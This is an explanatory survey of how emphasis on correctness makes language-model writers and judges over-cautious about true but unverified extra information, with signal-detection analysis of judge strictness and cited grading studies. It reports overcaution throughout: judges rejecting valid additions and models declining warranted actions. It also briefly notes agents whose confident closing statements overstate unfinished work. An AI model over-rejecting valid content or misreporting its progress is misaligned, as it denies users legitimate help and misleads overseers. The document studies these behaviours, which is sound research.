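# Over-caution about extra information when language models are trained or prompted to emphasise correctness

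## What counts as valid extra information

People use large language models to answer questions and to grade answers. Because these models can state falsehoods fluently, developers often instruct or train them to put factual correctness first. That emphasis may also lead a model to reject or leave out true and useful information only because it cannot confirm it.

This over-caution can appear in the model that produces an answer (the *writer*) or in a model that grades or compares answers (the *judge*). An over-cautious writer leaves out detail or declines to answer. A judge usually has a *reference answer*, which somebody has already accepted as correct, and an over-cautious judge marks a good answer down for containing more than the reference does.

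*CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), a study of automatic grading, includes a quiz question about which role an actress from the animated film *The Secret of NIMH* played in *A Patch of Blue*. The reference answer is "Selina D'Arcy", and the candidate answer is "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy". Anyone who knows the films would accept the candidate answer, because it names the right role and adds the name of the actress, which appears in neither the question nor the reference.

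Older grading methods get this wrong because they compare an answer's wording with a reference. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is the same string as a reference, so it fails the candidate. Token F1 counts shared words. Two of the candidate's eight words are in the reference, so its precision is 2/8. Both of the reference's words are in the candidate, so its recall is 2/2. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4, which is below the common pass mark of 0.5. Each additional true word that isn't in the reference would lower the score further.

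A language model used as a judge evaluates meaning, so it avoids this problem with word counts. But it faces a subtler problem, because the reference does not mention Hartman and the judge needs some other basis for accepting her name.

What the judge ought to do depends on the added claim, and there are four possibilities:

- The reference or source supports the claim. That Selina D'Arcy is a character in *A Patch of Blue* follows from the question and the reference together.
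- The claim is true but absent from the reference and source. Hartman's name is an example, and so is the fact that Selina is blind.
- Nobody can check the claim. An answer might describe what Hartman privately thought of the script.
- The claim is false. An answer might add that Hartman won the Academy Award for the part, when she received only a nomination.

Over-caution means treating true claims as false when they are absent from the reference. This mistake is easy to make because the reference doesn't mention Hartman's name, her private thoughts or her invented Oscar win. To tell these claims apart, a judge has to use what it learned in training, a source document or a search. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge with a reference summary but no source article flags correct sentences as errors. Whether a claim is "valid but unverified" therefore depends on what the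 judge has available. Hartman's nomination is unverified for a judge that has only a two-word reference, but a judge that can open an encyclopedia can easily check it.

An answer is *correct* if it gives what the question asked for and asserts nothing false. It is *helpful* to the extent that it serves the purpose of the person who asked. Once an answer contains the right response, adding another claim may well make it more helpful, but can't make it more correct and could make it incorrect. If a writer gets each added claim right 95% of the time, with independent errors, an answer with ten added claims is free of error only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). If only correctness counts, the writer does best to reply "Selina D'Arcy" and stop, even though that is little help to someone who asked because they were trying to remember the actress.

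Judge prompts often fail to separate the two standards. The prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) defines a correct answer as one with "accurate and complete information" and no factual errors, and tells the judge to check accuracy and completeness against a reference output. Completeness then means covering the reference, so a detail beyond it earns no credit. The detail may even count against the answer, because accuracy is also judged by comparison with the reference.

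### Extrinsic hallucination

Summarisation researchers had to deal with claims that were true but absent from the source before language models were commonly used as judges. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had four systems summarise 500 BBC news articles, each of which already had a one-sentence summary by its journalist. Three annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked any words that the article did not support, which the paper calls hallucinations. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents something in the article, while an *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that a reader could not infer from it.

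That definition applies whether or not the information is true. One article described how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. The journalist's summary and one language model's output both included "2016". The year is correct, but it counts as an extrinsic hallucination in both.

The annotators found extrinsic hallucinations in 73.1% of the journalists' own summaries, a higher share than for any of the four systems. They then checked the systems' hallucinations against Wikipedia and Google Search, and even for the best system, over 90% were erroneous. The test was harsh because a summary passed only if all three annotators judged it factual, which required evidence for everything in it. A summary with a correct year and an invented name therefore failed.

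A reader who rejected every summary with an unsupported addition would have been right about the best system roughly nine times in ten, so caution looked sensible. But the same reader would have rejected about three quarters of the journalists' summaries, nearly always wrongly if the journalists had their facts straight, which Maynez and colleagues presumed but did not check. Whether it makes sense to treat unconfirmed additions as false therefore depends on how unreliable the writer is, and a rule that worked for the summarisers of 2020 may not work for a better writer. Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting additions that were factual and improved the summary, but noted that the field had reached no consensus.

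In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) defined extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. Their example is a summary which adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article never mentions China. They granted that such additions can be true, and can be helpful because they bring in background knowledge. But they wrote that most of the literature treated them "with caution", because nobody could verify them from the source, which raised the risk of error. Tolerance was very low for summaries and for text generated from data tables, and higher for conversation, where keeping the user engaged also matters.

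The survey also records a disagreement about what "faithful" and "factual" mean. For Maynez and colleagues, a *faithful* summary keeps to its source and a *factual* one agrees with the world. Other researchers took the source as the standard of fact. Under their definition, a true statement from outside the source is not factual, so over-caution no longer looks like a mistake.

### Rules for grading extra detail

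Graders of short answers needed explicit policies, and the published ones differ most over detail that is true but unnecessary. An example is the answer "Selina D'Arcy, a part that brought Elizabeth Hartman an Academy Award nomination", where the nomination is real but the question didn't ask about it.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that a candidate answer can replace the reference answer if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds neither misleading information nor "excessive superfluous information". The relation is deliberately asymmetric, because a candidate can improve on its reference. For example, the reference answer was "HIV/AIDS" for a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, and raters approved of a candidate that added the use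 of immunosuppressive medication.

Whether Hartman's nomination passes depends on the word "excessive", which was used inconsistently. The question that decided the label asked raters whether the candidate answer conveyed the same information without "any misleading or superfluous information", which is stricter than the definition. A follow-up question then combined misleading and excessively superfluous additions under a single yes or no, so the dataset's more than 23,000 ratings don't distinguish answers that failed for a false addition from those that failed for a needless one. The dataset is also of little use for studying unverified claims, because the definition covers answers contained in a shared passage of text, which raters could use to check the extra information.

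*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts a second set of rules from quiz competitions, using the guidelines of a tournament organiser and of the television show *Jeopardy!*. Rule 4 accepts additional information that does not contradict the question or the initial answer, so the nomination passes. But Rule 6 rejects "any irrelevant or inaccurate description related to the question", and on a literal reading the nomination fails as irrelevant. The worked examples suggest a narrower purpose for Rule 6. In one, the question asks for the capital of France, and the answer "Paris is the largest city in France" is marked wrong because it is a true statement that answers a different question. However, the wording does not limit the rule to such cases, so a judge that applies it literally could penalise harmless detail.

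Rule 4 has the opposite weakness, because it can accept false detail along with true detail. In its worked example, the reference is "2009" and the answer "August 3, 2009" is graded correct. The reference supports only the year, so "August 4, 2009" would also pass because it does not contradict the reference.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gave its human graders the clearest of these policies. If the reference is "December 20", then "December 20, in Paris" is correct, provided the extra information is not incorrect and does not conflict with the rest of the answer. Graders would not penalise needless wordiness, and they would accept an answer that mentioned Hartman's nomination. A grader who did not know whether the extra information was true could mark the answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" and send it for review. This option suits claims that a grader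 cannot check, but few grading schemes include it. When the researchers copied the guidelines into a prompt for model judges, they kept the "maybe" option but also demanded a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Another of their prompts told judges to ignore any text beyond the part that answers the question, so even an answer that included the imaginary Oscar would pass.

Current grading prompts span the same range. The most widely copied comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Under its template, an answer is correct if it contains the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it. One of the template's example answers, which *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reprints, names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds their dates of birth,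 and it is graded "correct" even though the reference doesn't include the dates. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) still uses this template, and the judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also permits extra details that "do not change or contradict the answer". The prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) is even more lenient and accepts a response if any part of it agrees with the correct answer.

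*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) uses a strict rubric that reserves its top score of 5 for responses without "any inaccuracies, fabrications, or unsupported information". A true statement that the judge cannot find support for therefore rules out the top score, just as a fabrication does. This strictness makes sense in some settings, such as when a regulator needs to know what a drug label states and a true fact from elsewhere would not help. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with assessors from the US Food and Drug Administration to build *FDARxBench*, a test of questions about drug labels. When the label does not contain the information, the correct response is to abstain, even if the model could answer from outside knowledge.

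A grader may still reject extra information that its rules allow. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on each answer, at a setting that makes its output highly random, and read the answers on which its verdicts varied most. Correct answers that added information, or corrected an assumption in the question, came up repeatedly. For example, one answer correctly named the governor of Assam between February and May 1949, then added that he stayed in office until May 1950. Because of the randomness setting, these results show where the grader is uncertain but don't measure how often it errs in ordinary use.

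### How common such answers were

The best-known count of correct answers with extra information comes from the same study as the Selina D'Arcy example. Li and colleagues collected answers from Flan-T5 XL, LLaMA 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three question sets, and two annotators examined 250 of the answers. About 90% of the 250 were correct answers that exact match had rejected, and 52.4% of the 250 were correct with additional information under an earlier version of Rule 4.

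That figure comes from a sample of cases where two versions of a trained grading classifier disagreed. The sample deliberately over-represents difficult answers, so the figure does not measure how often model answers in general say more than the reference. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and the grader that failed on these answers was a string comparison. In a smaller analysis in PEDANTS, Li and colleagues also list answers more detailed than the reference among the main causes of error for exact match and token F1, though they do not reproduce the percentage.

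The count is mainly useful as history, because it shows why researchers gave up string comparison for short answers. It doesn't show how often a language model understands an extra claim but rejects it because it lacks confirmation. To find that out, researchers need to measure over-rejection, which is how often the model marks acceptable content as wrong, on answers already known to be good.

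## How judging tasks measure the tradeoff

A judge that accepts everything has an over-rejection rate of zero, but it also accepts every false claim. A measurement therefore has to track both valid and false additions. If a judge rejects more valid additions than before, it may have got worse at telling valid from false, or it may need less evidence to reject anything. The measurement also has to distinguish between these two causes, which signal detection theory does.

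### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects many answers that each contain one added claim, and we already know which additions are true. The *hit* rate, H, is the share of false additions that the judge rejects. The *false alarm* rate, FA, is the share of valid additions that it rejects. FA is therefore the over-rejection rate, and 1 − H is the over-acceptance rate.

The theory assumes that every addition gives the judge some amount of evidence that something is wrong. False additions give more on average, but a true one can give more than a false one, because an obscure truth can look more doubtful than a plausible falsehood. If we plot the evidence for true and false additions separately, we get two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory takes to be equally wide. The judge rejects any addition whose evidence is above some threshold.

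The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the judge's *sensitivity*, d'. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is its *criterion*, c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other systems' recommendations, describes c as the amount of evidence of a problem that a model requires before it rejects. A lower c means a stricter judge. Both quantities follow from the two rejection rates:

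d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve with that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 69% lies below a point half a standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.69) = 0.5. Similarly, z(0.84) = 1 and z(0.16) = −1. The conversion is needed because the same shift along the curve changes a percentage less near 0% or 100%. A shift of half a standard deviation raises 50% to 69%, but 93.3% only to 97.7%.

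### A stricter judge and a more discerning one

A judge that rejects 69% of false additions and 16% of valid ones has z(H) = 0.5 and z(FA) = −1, so d' = 1.5 and c = 0.25. If a new prompt makes this judge stricter but no better at telling valid additions from false ones, d' stays at 1.5 while c falls, say, to −0.5. Then z(H) = d'/2 − c = 1.25 and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c = −0.25, so the judge rejects 89% of false additions and 40% of valid ones.

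The table shows results for both versions on 100 additions, 90 valid and 10 false. It also includes a judge that has become more discerning, rejecting 89% of false additions but still only 16% of valid ones.

| Judge | d' | c | False additions rejected (of 10) | Valid additions rejected (of 90) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 83% | 77% |
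| Stricter | 1.5 | −0.5 | 8.9 | 36.1 | 63% | 75% |
| More discerning | 2.25 | −0.125 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 85% | 87% |

The stricter judge catches about 2 more false additions than the original judge but wrongly rejects about 22 more valid ones. The more discerning judge also catches about 2 more false additions, and it rejects no more valid ones than the original. The two judges look the same if you count only the false additions they catch.

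*Balanced accuracy*, in the last column, is the average of the share of false additions rejected and the share of valid additions accepted. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges. They show that it is a rescaled version of Youden's J, which here is H − FA, and point out that ordinary accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the mix of cases in the test. In the example, the stricter prompt cuts accuracy from 83% to 63% with 90 valid and 10 false additions, but would raise it from 71% to 86% with 10 valid and 90 false ones.

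Balanced accuracy doesn't have this fault and is a fair summary of how good a judge is overall, but it is a poor guide to which way the judge errs. It falls only from 77% to 75%, because the gain on false additions nearly cancels the loss on valid ones.

A strict criterion is over-cautious only when it is stricter than the mix of true and false claims and the harm from each kind of error can justify. Losing 22 valid additions to catch 2 false ones is worthwhile if accepting a false claim does more than about eleven times the harm of losing a true one, which is plausible for drug doses but unlikely for film trivia. In the equal-width version of the theory, the c that minimises total harm is ln(R)/d', where R is the number of valid additions per false one, multiplied by the harm of losing a valid addition relative to the harm of accepting a false one. With 90 valid and 10 false additions and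 equal harms, the best c is ln(9)/1.5, or about 1.5, which is far more lenient than either version of the judge. If 90% of additions are false, as was roughly true of the unsupported material in the machine summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied in 2020, the best c is about −1.5.

### Answers with many claims

Each answer so far has contained one addition, but real answers contain several, and many grading schemes fail the whole answer if any claim in it is false. The writer in the earlier example gets each claim right 95% of the time. Under such a scheme, 77% of its five-claim answers would pass, 60% of its ten-claim answers and 36% of its twenty-claim answers.

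The answers differ in how much detail they give, but the writer is equally reliable in all of them. Scoring the share of true claims would give about 95% at every length. Counting true claims would give an expected score of 9.5 for the ten-claim answer and 0.95 for the one-claim answer. All-or-nothing grading instead favours the one-claim answer, even if the judge never makes an error.

The judge's own errors compound in the same way if it checks each addition and rejects the whole answer when it rejects any of them. The original judge from the table accepts 84% of valid additions, so it passes an answer with ten true additions only about 18% of the time. The stricter judge accepts 60% of valid additions and passes the same answer about 0.6% of the time. With three true additions, the pass rates are 60% and 21%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they probably aren't.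 A judge that accepts one detail about an actress's career may well accept the next, so the pass rates would drop less sharply. Still, the grade for a long answer depends on both the judge's strictness and the number of claims it checks, so comparisons need answers with the same number of claims.

### What a change of prompt moves

An instruction to care about correctness could in principle lower c, raise d' or do both. Two studies from late 2026 measured c and d' separately while changing what a model was told or how it worked. Neither involved grading extra information, so their results concern how models give yes-or-no verdicts in general.

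In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether a human or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The study tested six base models and their *post-trained* versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. To shift the models' bias, Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt stating that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study. A sensible reader answers "AI" more readily when the stated share is higher, but gets no better at recognising AI writing.

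In many of the 72 comparisons between the 20% and 80% prompts, a model gave nearly the same answer to every text under at least one prompt, which left c little or no room to move. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, c shifted reliably every time, and d' shifted reliably in 3, with an average change of 0.10. Across all 72, d' changed reliably in 28, but in no consistent direction. The sentence therefore mainly affected the criterion, though d' sometimes changed too. The models were also poor at the task, with many d' values near or below zero, so the result may not hold for judges that discriminate well.

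An ideal observer that took the stated share as its starting point would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or about 2.77, between the two prompts. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the ideal observer. Laubrock tried a different wording of the sentence on two of these five, and it reduced the excess in both. If post-trained judges react to warnings about errors in the same way, telling one that errors are common could make it stricter than the true error rate warrants.

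Laubrock also found a kind of prompt that did raise sensitivity. When 16 correctly labelled examples preceded the text, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions on the chat messages and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, while 2 examples hardly helped. Labelled examples show what AI writing looks like in that collection, which a stated percentage does not. A bare instruction to put correctness first is more like the percentage, because it gives a judge no information about whether Elizabeth Hartman was nominated for an Academy Award.

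In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether an action was worth taking. A typical question describes a room that is very dry or dangerously wet and asks whether using a humidifier would be wise. A fixed rule determines the right answer to each of the 1,880 questions. Most of the models whose criterion the researchers could determine answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

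Rewording the question did little to reduce the models' reluctance. Dong and colleagues tried five paraphrases on 16 models, asking for instance whether the tool was "appropriate" or "the right tool", and at least 15 of the 16 were still reluctant under each paraphrase. This is consistent with Laubrock's result, because Laubrock's sentence gave the models a reason to favour one answer, while the paraphrases only reworded the question.

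Intervening inside the models did move the criterion. *Activation steering* adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. On a separate benchmark about when to call a software tool, steering raised how often one Mistral model called the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered c from 0.39 to −0.13 (here a lower c means readier to act), while accuracy fell by 3 points. Dong and colleagues then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies. The criterion moved toward acting in all four, and sensitivity did not change significantly in any, although for two the data were too noisy to rule out a modest change. Training on the correct answers did raise sensitivity, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points, but the sensitivity gain did not carry over to other benchmarks.

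Studies that change a rubric's strictness directly often report only how many verdicts flipped. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), moving from a strict to a lenient rubric flipped between 32% and 70.5% of four judges' verdicts, and at least 99% of the flips went from "unsafe" to "safe". A judge that became less cautious would produce this one-way pattern. But d' can't be calculated from the flips alone, because the flipped items could be any mix of harmless and harmful.

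The formula for d' can mislead when the two bell curves differ in width. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three models answer factual questions in 168,000 trials and treated the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. In every condition, this evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Suppose that, for the judge in the table, the evidence varies 1.5 times as much for valid additions as for false ones, and that a new prompt moves only the threshold, until the judge rejects 40% of valid additions. The judge would then reject 95% of false additions, and the calculated d' would rise from 1.5 to 1.9, as if the judge had become better at telling valid additions from false ones when it had only become stricter. Researchers can avoid this error by collecting graded scores and comparing the judge at several thresholds, as both Cacioli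 and Laubrock did.

### Publishing both error rates

Many evaluations of judges report one score, usually accuracy or F1. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single score can hide. Two bankers decided whether AI agents' work on 24 investment-banking tasks met each of 2,464 rubric criteria, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Automatic judges then assessed the same criteria. An over-rejection was a criterion that the judge marked unmet and the humans marked met, and an over-acceptance was the reverse.

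Their own judge, Gandalf, can run on different language models. In each pass over the data, it made about 111 over-rejections and 115 over-acceptances with Gemini 3 Flash, and about 266 and 22 with GPT-6.1-Sol. The F1 scores for detecting unmet criteria were 0.864 and 0.849, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but the Gemini version wrongly rejected 7% of the criteria that the work had met and the GPT version wrongly rejected 16%. Using the formulas above, the counts give a c of about 0.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.5 for GPT-6.1-Sol, a gap close to the one in the worked example. They also give a d' of about 2.6 and 2.9, so the stricter version was probably also a little better at telling met criteria from unmet ones, which the F1 scores didn't show either.

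Dücker and colleagues also tested the judge with and without a page of written guidance on banking conventions and how to inspect files. With the guidance, the judge marked criteria unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It found more of the real failures but also raised more false alarms, with no detectable change in F1. The guidance may have added little because the criteria in this test often stated the expected value outright.

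The two errors also cause different harms, which a score that weights them equally can't reflect. Dücker and colleagues argue that over-acceptance gives credit to deficient work, and that a model trained on such verdicts may learn to produce more of it. Over-rejection withholds credit from good work, which can slow learning or make a capable system look weak. Dücker and colleagues did not measure either effect.

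The problem affects language models used as judges as well as agents. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs whose accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. On one subset of the questions, some judges made only false-positive errors and others made only false-negative errors.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports success recall and fail recall for 27 judges. The judges read records of AI agents operating computers and phones and decided whether each of 1,019 runs had accomplished its task. *Success recall* is the share of successful runs a judge accepted, and *fail recall* is the share of failed runs it rejected. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 84.0% and 84.8%. Claude Haiku rejected 19% of successful runs and accepted 13% of failed ones, while Gemini rejected under 5% of successful runs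 and accepted 26% of failed ones.

Over-acceptances outnumbered over-rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Failed runs made up 57% of the set, which explains only a small part of this imbalance. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work, and a confident closing statement often led them to accept an unfinished task as finished. Most of the judges were too trusting on this task, which suggests that language models are not over-cautious by nature, and making the judges stricter could well have helped.

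But the study cannot show how judges treat valid but unverified information, because its rules required judges to reject it. The human annotators marked a run as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer that it had not obtained or checked through the computer, and the judges' prompt contained the same rule. Accepting such an answer therefore counted as an over-acceptance.

*OSReward* also includes a harder set of 284 runs, about 70% of which were failures. The best judge's accuracy on this set was 69.7%, about the same as a judge would get by rejecting every run. But its balanced accuracy was also 69.7%, compared with 50% for a judge that rejects every run.

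### ContextualJudgeBench

A benchmark's labels can also build in a preference about extra information. ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Does Context Matter?*, contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on a supplied text, and asks a judge to pick the better one in each pair. The researchers apply their criteria in a strict order:

1. *Refusal.* If one response declines to answer, it wins when the text doesn't contain the answer and loses when it does.
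2. *Faithfulness.* If both responses give an answer, the one whose statements the text supports wins.
3. *Completeness.* If both are faithful, the one that covers more of the essential information wins.
4. *Conciseness.* If both are equally complete, the one without extraneous material wins, even if that material is factual.

An added detail counts in a response's favour at step 3 if it is essential and the text supports it. A supported but unnecessary detail counts against the response at step 4. A detail that the text doesn't support counts against the response at step 2, whether or not it is true, before the judge considers whether it is useful.

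In one of the paper's examples, the question is who has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, and the text concerns the 2015 draft. The losing answer adds that the Los Angeles Lakers had the second pick in 2015, "giving them the number one pick in the 2018 NBA draft". The Lakers did pick second in 2015, but the Phoenix Suns had the first pick in 2018. The paper objects that the added material can't be verified from the text, and this objection would apply equally if both claims were true.

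Xu and colleagues chose this order because businesses that deploy such systems usually want answers that keep to a trusted document. The policy is reasonable for that purpose, but a judge could score perfectly on the faithfulness pairs by rejecting everything the text doesn't support, even if it couldn't tell true additions from false ones. For several of the question-answering sources, a language model wrote the unfaithful answers with deliberate errors, so the results don't show separately how judges treated true but unsupported claims.

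The results show that judges readily accepted extra material when the text supported it. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and had to choose correctly both times, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. OpenAI's o1, the best model overall at 55.3%, reached 84.4% on faithfulness in question answering but only 15.3% on conciseness. Many of the conciseness pairs set an answer against a copy padded with quotations from the text, and the judges tended to choose the longer version. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current judges may do better. The tendency to choose longer answers still complicates any test of extra information, because it counteracts over-caution and could hide it.

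### The design of a clean test

A test of whether stressing correctness makes a judge more discerning or only stricter needs three versions of each answer. For the question about *A Patch of Blue* they could be:

- **No addition:** "Selina D'Arcy."
- **Valid addition:** "Selina D'Arcy, a part that brought Elizabeth Hartman an Academy Award nomination."
- **False addition:** "Selina D'Arcy, a part that won Elizabeth Hartman an Academy Award."

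The last two versions have almost the same length, style and subject, but differ in one fact. The reference answer is "Selina D'Arcy" in all three cases, so the judge can't use it to check the addition. The judge grades every version under a neutral prompt and again under one that stresses correctness, with the same model, temperature and output format. Temperature must stay fixed because Cacioli found that changing it shifted both sensitivity and criterion.

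For each prompt, H is measured on the false additions and FA on the valid ones. Suppose the neutral prompt yields an H of 69% and an FA of 16%, as in the worked example. If the correctness prompt yields 89% and 40%, it has only made the judge stricter. If it yields 89% and 16%, the judge has become better at telling false additions from valid ones. If it yields 69% and 40%, the prompt has only made the judge worse, with d' falling to 0.75.

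The version with no addition is the control. If the judge also rejects more plain correct answers under the new prompt, it has become harsher in general, and only the further rise in rejections of answers with valid additions is a reaction to the extra information. A fourth version, padded to the same length with harmless repetition, would show how much of that reaction is due to length.

Some judges are biased toward a particular answer word, which can look like strictness. Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reversed form, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four of the 16 models they tested mostly answered "no" to both forms, so their apparent reluctance to act was largely a bias toward the word "no". A grading test can guard against this by asking in half the trials whether the answer is acceptable and in the other half whether it should be rejected.

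Researchers can also show the judge the valid and false versions side by side and ask which is better. A general reluctance to accept additions applies equally to both versions, so it doesn't affect the choice. Under the equal-width assumption, a judge with a d' of 1.5 picks the valid version about 86% of the time, however strict it is. If a correctness prompt raises rejections without changing this figure, it has probably moved only the criterion.

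The additions should range from well-known facts to obscure ones, with results reported separately, because a judge can't tell valid additions from false ones where it has no knowledge. The test also has to be fairly large. With 200 valid and 200 false additions, the 95% margin of error in the worked example is about ±0.28 for sensitivity (d') and ±0.14 for the criterion (c). That is enough to easily detect the criterion's move from 0.25 to −0.5, but it could miss a real change of 0.2 in d'. A report that finds no significant change in sensitivity should therefore give the range of changes that the data could not exclude.

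## Experiments that change the judge's instructions

No published experiment appears to have run this test in full. Several studies changed a judge's instructions, its threshold for accepting an answer, or the material accompanying an answer. But none separately scored additions that were valid but unverified, so their evidence about extra information is indirect.

Existing prompts could be used for a direct test. The rubric in *Can We Trust the Judges?* lists unsupported information as a fault, alongside inaccuracies and omissions. By contrast, the judge in *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about companies' financial filings, is not allowed to penalise information that is "merely absent" from the reference, because a judge without the filings can't tell whether an addition is unsubstantiated. It can mark an answer down only for directly contradicting the reference.

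Under the rubric, the answer about Selina D'Arcy could lose a mark for mentioning Elizabeth Hartman's nomination. Under the *Fin-RATE* prompt, it would lose no marks for the nomination or for the invented Academy Award. If researchers graded the same set of answers with both prompts, they could count the valid additions that the rubric penalises and the false ones that the *Fin-RATE* prompt does not.

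### Stricter thresholds and personas

Researchers can make a judge stricter without changing its instructions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, had judges estimate the probability that a short factual answer was correct, without a reference answer. They then raised the probability needed for acceptance, which changed the judges' criterion but not their estimates. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of a model's answers. Four judges at this setting accepted between 13% and 45% of right answers about the capitals of former states, and between 54% and 92% of right answers about the capitals of present-day ones. They rejected more of the right answers about former states because they gave those answers lower probabilities. One judge put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96 and still rejected the answer, because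 acceptance required more than 0.98. The answers were too short to contain much extra information.

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small language models acting as judges a "Strict" persona, one of six system prompts used to test whether framing could sway a verdict. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's worked solution, and ruled the solution correct or incorrect. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each setting produced 64,824 verdicts. The researchers ran five judges with the persona twice, once limited to a ten-token verdict and once with room to reason at length.

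In six of the ten comparisons, the persona changed accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. The large effects were in weaker judges that reasoned before answering. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.7% to 78.3%, and Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7%. Phi-4-mini lost only 1.4 points when it had to answer without reasoning first, so the reasoning may have given the persona more opportunity to affect its verdict. Laddha and colleagues attribute the big drop to the judge second-guessing correct answers, which is over-rejection, but they report only accuracy, not how often the judge rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones.

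These judges were also given the correct final answer. A capable judge can check a number against a reference whatever its persona, so it is unsurprising that the persona barely affected the best judges. The reference doesn't settle whether extra information is true, so an instruction can influence the verdict more when a response includes it.

An older experiment is closer to that situation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued for opposing answers to a question about a text the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the text, and the system marked each quotation as verified or unverified. With the first prompts, the judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers then explained the marks more clearly and added advice on how to weigh them.

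To test the new prompt, the researchers made one side's quotations unverified. The judge's accuracy was high when that side was defending the wrong answer and low when it was defending the right one. The researchers wanted this result, since a debater who invents quotations should lose. But it also shows that a prompt can lead a judge to discount a sound argument because it isn't marked as verified. Whether the instruction helps in practice depends on how often true claims go unmarked. True quotations in the debates could easily be marked as verified, but there is no similar way to mark a true fact from outside a reference answer.

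### Strict exam graders

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark a practical computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had already marked each paper out of 35, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The study measures a model by its average error, the mean absolute difference between its total and the average of the two human totals.

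The neutral prompt described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict prompt described it as harsh and added two rules. The first required the minimum defensible score for any task that was incomplete or buggy, or that deviated from the rubric. The second was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The lenient, rigorous and exacting prompts each had their own short description and included neither rule.

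With the rest of the prompt unchanged, 14 of 17 open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) had an average error of at least 8 points under the strict version. Only 2 of 13 models had an error that large under the rigorous version, and the same was true under the exacting version. GLM-4-32B, for instance, had an average error of 2.7 points as a rigorous grader and 9.7 as a strict one.

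The rules caused the large errors, and the harsh tone had little effect. Using the word "harsh" without the rules changed each of three models' results by less than two points. When the researchers kept both rules but called the grader fair, Mistral-Small-24B still had an average error of 25 points, about what it would get by giving every student zero. The rule against partial credit by itself made Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B give nearly every student zero. A general appeal to rigour may therefore have much less effect than a rule for doubtful cases, such as "treat unsupported claims as errors".

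The commercial models were steadier. Habibullah and colleagues also ran the prompts on a machine-learning exam from another course, taken by 1,038 students and worth about 65 points. The table gives average errors for some of the models they tested with three versions of the same base prompt.

| Model | Exam | Lenient | Neutral | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Computer vision | 1.79 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
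| GPT-5.5 | Computer vision | 2.25 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | Computer vision | 2.69 | 4.69 | 6.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Machine learning | 8.30 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
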